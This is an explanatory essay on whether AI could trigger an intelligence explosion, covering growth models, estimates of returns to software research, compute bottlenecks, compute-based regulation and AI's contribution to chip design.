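A pause in chip progress would not necessarily delay the uploads for long either. Yudkowsky imagined that chips stop improving in 2020 and that the next breakthrough takes ten years of work. If the uploads had started at human speed in 2008, their speed would have doubled eight times by then. They would be thinking 256 times as fast as people and would finish the ten years of work in about two weeks.

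Yudkowsky insisted that none of this would really happen. He had assumed that robots and sensors speed up along with the chips, so that the engineers can build and test things as fast as they think. He had also assumed that the customers and investors run on the chips, and that chip technology meets no physical limits, although known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time. The model also leaves out what he considered the more important possibility, that minds could become better as well as faster.

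The same method can also predict a slowdown. Yudkowsky described it as taking a curve of progress over time and making progress itself set the pace. If returns diminish steeply enough, the new curve rises more slowly than the old one. He thought that a self-improving AI's progress would almost always either halt rapidly or explode, and that steady growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

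### A delay that thinking cannot shorten

Steady growth can also occur when one stage of the work takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of chips at first takes 18 months, with 12 months of thinking and six of fabrication. Each generation doubles the speed at which the engineers think, but fabrication always takes six months.

| Generation | Human engineers (months) | Uploads, everything speeds up (months) | Uploads, fabrication takes 6 months (months) |
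|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| Limit for later generations | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Total for eight generations | 144 | about 36 | about 72 |

With the delay, each step takes at least six months, so speed never becomes infinite. It ends up doubling every six months, which is still exponential growth and three times as fast as before. Computers become 256 times as fast in about six years instead of 12.

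In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) makes the same point about bottlenecks in general, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. In the illustration, fabrication initially takes a third of the time, so the process can become at most three times as fast.

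If fabrication also keeps getting faster, infinitely many generations can again fit into a finite time. For example, if each generation cuts fabrication time by a tenth, the fabrication stages add up to 60 months and the thinking stages to 24, for a total of seven years. Real factories could not keep this up forever, but the example shows that even slow improvement in fabrication matters a great deal over many generations.

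Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that the time needed to build new sensors and tools might slow a self-improving AI, much as late neutrons slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without them the reaction would have died away. Because it depended on these late neutrons, the reaction doubled only every two minutes, and the physicists shut it down after 28 minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

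How much a delay matters depends on the field. Mathematicians need little besides time to think, but astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescopes. Yudkowsky pointed out that most laboratories close at night. He inferred that their progress must depend more on the researchers than on the equipment, because otherwise someone would keep the equipment running. But chip factories run day and night, so by the same test their progress seems to depend more on equipment, as it does in astronomy.

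Yudkowsky also argued that the delay might not last. People have had little reason to build very fast tools, because their own slow brains would still hold them back. If tools became the main obstacle, an AI would invest in better ones. He suggested that an AI able to predict protein structures might order custom proteins from a laboratory and use them to build tiny machines, which could then make chips without a large factory.

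Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program has predicted many protein structures accurately since 2020, but chips are still made in large factories. This shows that predicting structures was not enough to change how chips are made. It does not refute Yudkowsky, who was imagining a much more capable AI that would also design the machines.

### Growth across an economy

Hanson called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" and said it left out the usual parts of even the simplest models of economic growth. In a real economy, dozens of things improve together and many of them speed each other up, yet growth is usually exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two things that help each other, and ignores everything else, including diminishing returns, can show growth running to infinity. Hanson argued that a real explosion would require the feedback loop between them to be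 much stronger than the effects that weaken it.

Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that people could use computer tools to make better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made the team dramatically better, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users.

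Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips". A better mouse did little to change how fast his team could think of the next invention. Yudkowsky also argued that past growth rates are a poor guide because human brains stayed the same throughout, whereas a self-improving AI would change the intelligence doing the improving. This is a good reason not to extend old growth curves into the future, but it does not show how strong the feedback from self-improvement would be.

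Hanson also doubted that one AI could outpace the rest of the world. Companies buy from each other, share technical standards and learn each other's secrets, so the benefits of an invention spread. If many AI developers built on each other's work, he wrote, AI as a whole might improve very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. His argument applies well to chips, because an AI that designs them still needs a factory, and the factory needs suppliers.

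Yudkowsky answered that even if no AI pulled far ahead of the others, all of them together could pull far ahead of people. Hanson himself had predicted in 1998 that an economy of uploads would grow very fast, doubling in between a month and a year. Their disagreement about whether a single AI would dominate matters for who would hold power, but it does not settle whether AI systems could improve chips faster than human engineers.

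### When each improvement takes more work

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back, so the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. According to an economic study he cites, the productivity of research on chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more labour and money into it. Thorstad argues that even a small decline of this kind, repeated over many rounds of self-improvement, would greatly slow progress.

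Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but Yudkowsky's model can incorporate the decline. If chips doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, there were about 21 doublings, and each took about 14% more research effort than the one before. But the uploads think twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes them about 57% as long as the last. The doublings take 18 months, 10.3 months, 5.9 months and so on, for a total of about 42 months, compared with 36 without the decline.

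Under the model's other assumptions, the historical decline in returns postpones the infinity by only six months. Preventing the infinity would require each doubling to take at least twice as much effort as the one before. Returns might fall that steeply in future, but on average they did not between 1971 and 2014.

This calculation treats all the extra effort as thinking. Thorstad notes that much of it was money, and that a new chip factory now costs billions of dollars. Faster thinking does not build a factory or mine its materials. If each generation in the illustration with six months of fabrication also took 14% longer to fabricate than the last, fabrication alone would take more than 18 months by the tenth generation. The uploads would then take longer to produce a generation than the human engineers did at the start. Diminishing returns therefore do the most damage in the stages that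 thinking cannot speed up.

Physical limits are a separate problem. Thorstad writes that the best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing in more of them makes heat harder to control. Many forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s or thought it already had. Yudkowsky believed that the ultimate limits of computation were still very far away, and his uploads would get through a ten-year pause in two weeks. But they could do so only if they could find the next technology mainly by thinking. If it takes years of experiments and construction, the pause will last years of calendar time.

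Thorstad also argues that more computing power adds surprisingly little intelligence. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. This matters for an AI that needs much more computing power to have slightly better ideas, but not for Yudkowsky's uploads, who become faster rather than cleverer. But chess ratings are a weak example because their scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

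Other models that predict infinite growth also need evidence about research effort. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. He based it partly on the idea that computers had doubled in power every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as systems get better. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because it took far more research to keep chips improving. He also cites a 1960 model that fitted past population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations later projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

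By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster chips to drive an intelligence explosion. As a teenager he used to ask what would happen to Moore's law once computers were doing the research. He now thought that building a new chip factory was so slow that an AI would do it only after running out of other options, such as rewriting its own programs or spreading onto more existing computers.

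## How far software can improve on fixed hardware

An AI that rewrites its own programs does not have to wait for new hardware. If each improvement brought the next one sooner, AI progress could accelerate on existing chips. Researchers call this possibility a *software intelligence explosion*. It would also require improvements to continue after the supply of computing power, or *compute*, had stopped growing.

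### How researchers measure progress in software

*Algorithmic progress* means reaching the same performance with less computation. The simplest way to measure it is to train old and new systems to the same standard and compare how much computation each needs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a study from OpenAI, did this for image recognition. The best method of 2019 needed one forty-fourth of the computation that the best method of 2012 needed, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

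The OpenAI researchers thought this figure might be far too low, because it covers only a task that the older method could already do. Other tasks could not have been done in 2012 with any practical amount of computation, and for those the reduction would be far larger.

Because retraining old language models just to compare them is expensive, researchers more often estimate how much models should have improved from extra computation alone, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) examined 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed to reach a given performance in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, halved about every eight months, with a wide uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14 months.

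Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes long comparisons difficult. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on a single scale so they could compare models with no tests in common. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match last year's model with about a sixth of the computation.

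Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the gains from better training text from those due to better recipes for building models. They took one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Over the period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Most of this gain resembles, in the comparison with people, a richer culture to learn from more than a better brain.

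The computation needed to run a finished model matters too, because it determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. The estimate is based on the prices of open-weight models and adjusts for cheaper hardware.

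| What became more efficient | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training image classifiers | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Pretraining language models | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Pretraining small language models (data and recipes multiplied together) | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Running models at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold |
| Reaching a given score across many tests | up to 2025 | about sixfold |

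### What the leading companies have disclosed

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Public estimates of training computation had typically been too high.

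Those errors would also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. Anyone who overestimates the computation behind recent models will credit too much of their improvement to hardware and too little to software, so some of the rates in the table may be too low.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI expressed it as the logarithm of *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

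*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, at 0.156 a year. The usual relationship between loss and computation would have suggested a slowdown.

Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so algorithmic progress did not necessarily become seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute would have taken effect within a few months. If so, the fast rate will not last.

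Broader measures of ability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's suggestion that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output when working on a problem.

Loss also doesn't measure the gains from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on most of its measures when "reasoning" models like o3 arrived. Companies began to use more computation for each answer at about that time, so better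 software does not explain the whole acceleration.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Progress can be fast without accelerating. The best-known analysis of whether it would accelerate is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They imagined AI systems that can do every part of AI research, running on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets those chips run more researchers, whereas in Yudkowsky's 2008 model the researchers think faster because their chips improve.

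Many copies of an AI model could work as researchers from the start. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power needed to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If each copy needed hours to match a few seconds of an expert's work, the copies would amount to a small workforce at first, but that workforce would grow as the software became more efficient.

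Improvements also become harder to find. Eth and Davidson describe the balance between these two effects with a single number, the *returns to research* (*r*), which is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking, because each AI takes less computation to run or thinks better.

To double software, researchers must multiply their cumulative work by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce is now twice as large. The time it takes changes by a factor of

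2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1, the work and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes as long as the last and growth is exponential. The table shows what happens when r is above or below 1 if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Doubling | Workforce | Research needed, r = 0.7 | Days, r = 0.7 | Research needed, r = 1.3 | Days, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
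| 2nd | 2 | 2.7 | 40 | 1.7 | 26 |
| 3rd | 4 | 7.2 | 54 | 2.9 | 22 |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. At r = 1.3, each takes about 15% less time, and infinitely many would fit into about 200 days. Real progress would be finite, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and r would fall to zero as software approached it.

Even in the slower case, where r = 0.7, the first five doublings of software would take about 300 days, a 32-fold improvement. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also comes from better chips and more spending. So once AI can do all of AI research, progress could stay fast for a year without an explosion.

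### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms in general, in which the median improvement was about 28% a year. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year over a similar period. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of 4, which they advise readers to treat with particular caution.

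They give more weight to image recognition, for which Epoch AI put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much a game-playing AI learns from its data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for gains that these studies miss. Better prompts and software tools can multiply the benefit of better training, and models also acquire new abilities. Each adjustment might double r. They settled on a range of 1 to 4 for r, but the adjustments are judgements, and several of the estimates are close to 1 without them.

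Tadepalli objected to treating all research as interchangeable. If it were, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore split the condition for an intelligence explosion in two. The compute needed for a given amount of AI labour has to fall fast enough, or a fixed set of chips will supply too little labour. The share of research that only people can do also has to shrink fast enough, or a growing number of AI researchers will end up waiting for the same few humans.

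For the cost of labour, Tadepalli combined several estimates of efficiency and compared them with staff growth at AI companies. His version of r was 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

He estimated the shrinking human share from METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete half the time. Task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of this growth to software and estimated that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return was 3.45, but it could be anywhere from 0.60 to 8.22.

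Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence. The more useful result is that almost half the uncertainty came from one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. His model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration. They assumed an r of 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They used Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which a gain of 6.5 points corresponds to about 2.7 times as much training computation. To sustain the acceleration, a 6.5-point gain would also have to multiply research effort by about 2.7, an increase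 of roughly 15% per point.

The real gain per point seemed lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that had given engineers no clear benefit. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues thought this was very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, compounded.

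This does not contradict Eth and Davidson, whose model begins when AI can do all the research. In 2026 people still did some of the research, and the benefit from each point was rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

There is also evidence that AI agents doing research ran out of ideas sooner than people did. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars of each attempt. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. If AI helps only with the easier parts of research, progress may come in a spurt and then slow until AI can help with the rest.

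### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates come from a period when compute grew very quickly. If the growing supply of chips made the software improvements possible, r would be lower on fixed hardware.

Human history has the same complication, because the number of people grew from a few million before farming to more than eight billion, while each brain stayed much the same. The closest human example of a fixed stock of hardware may be a small isolated population such as Tasmania's, where some crafts improved and others disappeared.

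Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested how far software gains depend on scale. They retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli's summary, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run supplied a factor of about 2,700, while gains that were the same at every scale supplied a factor of only 2.6.

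A new method can save proportionally more computation on larger jobs. Suppose it needs only the 0.9th power of the operations that the old one needed. A job that used to take 10^10 operations now takes 10^9, a tenfold saving, while one that used to take 10^20 takes 10^18, a hundredfold saving. A company using this method would see its efficiency rise as it enlarged its models, even if nobody invented anything else, but its efficiency would stop rising if it stopped enlarging them.

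This could change r a lot. A factor of 2.6 over 11 years is about 9% a year, and dividing that by the growth in research staff that Tadepalli used gives an r of about 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the same study as showing a 1.5-fold gain per year at small scale, which would give about 0.5. Patel and Han's results for small models, which came mostly from better data, would give about 0.7. These are rough estimates that combine figures from different years, but all three are below 1.

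However, an AI company with a fixed stock of chips would be working at the largest scale anyone had yet used, and many methods that suit that scale would probably still be undiscovered. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale before moving on to the next. If so, progress on fixed hardware would continue for a while and then slow more steeply than past data imply.

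*Algorithmic progress in language models* found almost no sign that the benefit of new methods depended on scale, but it fitted curves to published results from many different models, which makes such an effect hard to detect. Gundlach and colleagues tested this more directly by changing one innovation at a time, although they had to extrapolate to the largest scales. Cunningham and colleagues regard the dependence on scale as established.

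AI companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were planning to use ever more compute. If their compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of what they had, as university laboratories already do to some extent. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware could look for such methods from the start, though nobody knows how many exist.

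Some historical evidence supports the idea that hardware directs research. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is the best idea. For example, researchers had developed many of the central methods of neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks did not succeed until researchers could run them on graphics chips.

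This history supports both sides. Good ideas can go unused for decades because no suitable machines are available, so an AI that could not change its chips might be unable to use the best ideas. But its existing chips might also suit good ideas that people had overlooked.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If a laboratory can run only 100 large experiments a month and already has enough people to design them, another million researchers may add very little. This limit is the *compute bottleneck*. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent progress.

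Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether compute is a bottleneck. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies' response shows how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 2% more compute per researcher.

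Whitfill and Wu tried two versions of the model and got opposite results.

| What research needs besides people | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of any kind | 2.58 | Researchers can largely replace compute |
| Experiments close in size to the leading models | −0.10, effectively zero | Extra researchers are of little use without more experiments |

The same history fits both versions because the price of each operation fell, while leading models grew so much that an experiment near their size cost more every year. In the first version, companies bought far more computation as it became cheaper, so it seems to have replaced labour. In the second, they kept paying for large experiments as these became more expensive, so the companies seem to have had no alternative.

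If the first version is right, a software explosion is possible as long as the difficulty of finding new ideas does not rise too quickly. If the second is right, the fixed number of experiments limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

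Their data cannot settle the matter. They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, but the second version requires measuring how it changed. The ratio may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research and development compute on experiments in 2024 and only 10% on final training runs.

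Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that AI researchers could work around the bottleneck. One is that more efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, anyone with a laptop could run experiments on models of that quality. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the leading models as much as the models used in experiments, so the gap between them stays the same. Experiments that need less compute help only if researchers can learn what they need from models well below the leading ones.

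Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. If AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions, they would need fewer large experiments each year. But Gundlach and colleagues note that an innovation that depends on scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so small tests could be especially likely to miss the most valuable ideas.

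AI researchers might also waste less compute. They could find bugs before starting an experiment, choose more informative tests and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. They could concentrate on prompts and software tools, which need little compute to test. These savings would raise the ceiling, but a laboratory can eliminate waste only once. The ceiling would keep rising only if the researchers kept finding better ways to learn from each experiment.

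Training takes time as well as compute, so if each new model needs months of it, progress has a fixed delay like the one in chip fabrication. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could put ten times as much effective computation into the next model and still finish in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

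They lowered their estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware. The lower end applies if progress needs large experiments, and the upper end if prompts and tools alone can achieve a lot. No experiment has yet held a laboratory's compute constant while greatly increasing the number of researchers, so this range also rests on judgement.

### Rules that count chips or computation

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on counting hardware or the operations it performs, which are easier to count than ideas. For instance, a government could track who owns powerful chips, or require safety tests for any model that takes more than a certain number of operations to train.

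A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as software improves. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after that. Even at threefold a year, the number of operations needed would fall to a ninth in two years. A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would already not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026.

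Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would need to know how fast efficiency was rising, and estimates range from less than twofold to sixfold or more a year. Each reduction would also bring more developers under the rule.

Limits on chips would remain effective to the extent that progress in software depends on chips. If the best new methods appear only at larger scales, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would discover fewer of them. If large experiments are the bottleneck, limiting chips also limits research. Gundlach and colleagues expect that restrictions on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. But if r stays above 1 on fixed hardware, a company could greatly increase its AI's abilities without buying anything a regulator would notice.

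A freeze on new chips might also come too late to stop a dangerous advance. In Eth and Davidson's model, if the freeze began when AI could do all of AI research, software could still improve about 30-fold in the following year at r = 0.7.

Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits for pretraining loss, a measure of the models themselves, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers this much better than counting compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

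Kaplan welcomed the idea of limiting pretraining loss but saw problems with it. The limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which it would not cover and which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much a model can improve while its pretraining loss stays about the same.

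Eth and Davidson recommend that companies measure their own software progress and share the results with trusted outsiders. They also recommend that companies test how much AI research each new model can do, and agree not to let software progress exceed some multiple of its recent pace, such as five times, without stronger security and outside supervision.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion occurs only if efficiency rises fast enough, so he suggests limiting efficiency directly. At his central estimate, reducing the return on efficiency research by about 6% would prevent an explosion, but at the top of his range the reduction would have to be about 60%. Regulators do not yet have the data to tell which figure is closer.

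## Whether AI can improve chips faster than engineers do

Better software can get only so much out of a given set of chips. Beyond that limit, an AI would need better chips. The third claim in the comparison with human history is that an AI could redesign its chips faster than outside engineers do.

Nobody can directly compare how fast AI and engineers improve chips, because the two work together. Chip companies already use AI in their design software, and AI companies have hired chip engineers. The evidence is about how much time AI saves those engineers, how much it improves their chips, and how long the rest of the work takes.

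### From an idea to a working chip

Engineers begin a new chip with its architecture, deciding which calculations it should be good at, how much memory it needs and how its parts will communicate. They then write the logic, code that specifies what every circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock. In verification they simulate this code to find mistakes, and in layout they decide where the transistors and wires go. Finally they send the design to a factory, a step called *tape-out*.

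Everything up to that point is thinking, helped by a great deal of computation, and the rest is physical work. The factory prints the circuits onto silicon discs layer by layer, shining light through patterned masks. Packaging joins each chip to its memory and connections, and technicians then install it in a data centre with power and cooling.

Designing a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a top AI chip, with each stage taking at least three months. Verification alone often takes up more than half the schedule, according to the essay *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026).

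OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, runs finished models and is not meant for training new ones (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said in its June announcement that the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believed was a record for an advanced chip of this kind.

Those nine months start from the first logic code, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by OpenAI's engineers. The architecture dates from late 2024. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count from when the team was hired in mid-2024, which makes about 16 months to tape-out in November 2025.

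The two accounts also differ on when the first samples arrived. According to the talk, OpenAI's coding agent was running on the chip in early 2026, but Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that the team had worked with physical chips for only three months. They expect production to increase during 2027, with most chips coming late in the year. Nvidia's Rubin chip, which taped out a month before Jalapeño, began reaching customers about ten months later.

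| Stage | Kind of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | thinking | three months or more |
| Logic design | thinking | three months or more |
| Verification | thinking and simulation | often over half the design schedule |
| Layout | thinking and computation | three months or more |
| Tape-out | handover to the factory | 18–36 months after the start at the leading edge |
| Fabrication and packaging of first samples | physical | from a few months to about six |
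| Mass production | physical | starts roughly 10 to 14 months after tape-out |
| Installation | physical | about two years to build a new gigawatt data centre |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Companies usually build the data centre while others are still designing and making the chips, so the two years do not add in full to the total.

Jalapeño will have taken about three and a half years from hiring the team to producing most of the chips. The nine months are about a fifth of that, so even if AI had eliminated them, producing most of the chips would still have taken almost three years.

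Companies release chips more often than this because they work on several generations at once. In August 2026, OpenAI was well into its second generation and had started planning a third. But overlapping generations do not shorten the feedback loop. A chip cannot do much to speed up the design of its successor until enough copies are running, and by then engineers may have finished that design. In Yudkowsky's 2008 model, by contrast, the engineers began running on each new chip as soon as they had designed it.

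### What AI has contributed to chip designs

AI in chip design first attracted wide attention at the layout stage. In 2018 Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, then at Google, began working with the team behind TPUs, the company's own AI chips. Mirhoseini recalls in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* that they had used AI to assign the parts of a neural network to different chips, but knew little about chip design.

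Google's method, later named AlphaChip, places large blocks such as banks of memory on a grid, one at a time. After the last placement, it receives a score based on estimates of the length and crowding of the wires. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring placements more likely. The Google team reported in a 2021 *Nature* paper that the method took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months.

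Chip researchers led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method and found no clear advantage over older software. Google replied that the researchers had skipped the practice on earlier chips that the method needs, and had trained it too briefly. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, Kahng's group responded in 2025 with a test that started from Google's pretrained model and trained it until more training stopped helping. Simulated annealing, an older technique that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, still did as well or better, with less time and computing power.

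Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of TPU, so the method clearly produces layouts good enough to build. The dispute is over what to compare those layouts with. Beating an engineer who arranges blocks by hand is easier than beating the best conventional program, and only a comparison with that program shows what AI has added.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, worked on a chip's logic. Language models proposed changes to code, an automatic test scored each version, and the best versions were changed again. The system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. However, its developers noted that ordinary design software had independently found the same saving at a later stage. Language models could therefore improve circuit code written by experts, but the finished chip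 may have gained little.

Such searches will probably become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a search that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years.

OpenAI used AI more widely on its Jalapeño chip. The company says AI-assisted design made the units that multiply matrices 10% smaller and another set of arithmetic units 8% smaller. If the matrix units took up a third of the chip, for example, a 10% reduction would free about 3% of the chip's area. ServeTheHome reports a 56% gain over a human baseline on one kind of multiplication circuit, but a single circuit is a small part of a chip.

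Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview quoted in the essay on the nine-month chip that engineers had the AI search for better settings for components they had already optimised, which saved weeks. He did not think it had found anything that human designers could not have. Engineers said that one of the improvements was already about twentieth on their own list, and that they would have needed at least another month to get to it.

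OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives AI more of the credit. According to OpenAI, AI made the nine-month schedule possible by shortening each round of design, measurement and verification. The engineers could make major changes until the day they froze the logic, which matters because the chip has to suit fast-changing AI models. But the June announcement also credited the expertise of Broadcom, which turned OpenAI's logic into a chip that a factory could make. No second team did the same job without AI, so nobody can measure precisely how much AI contributed.

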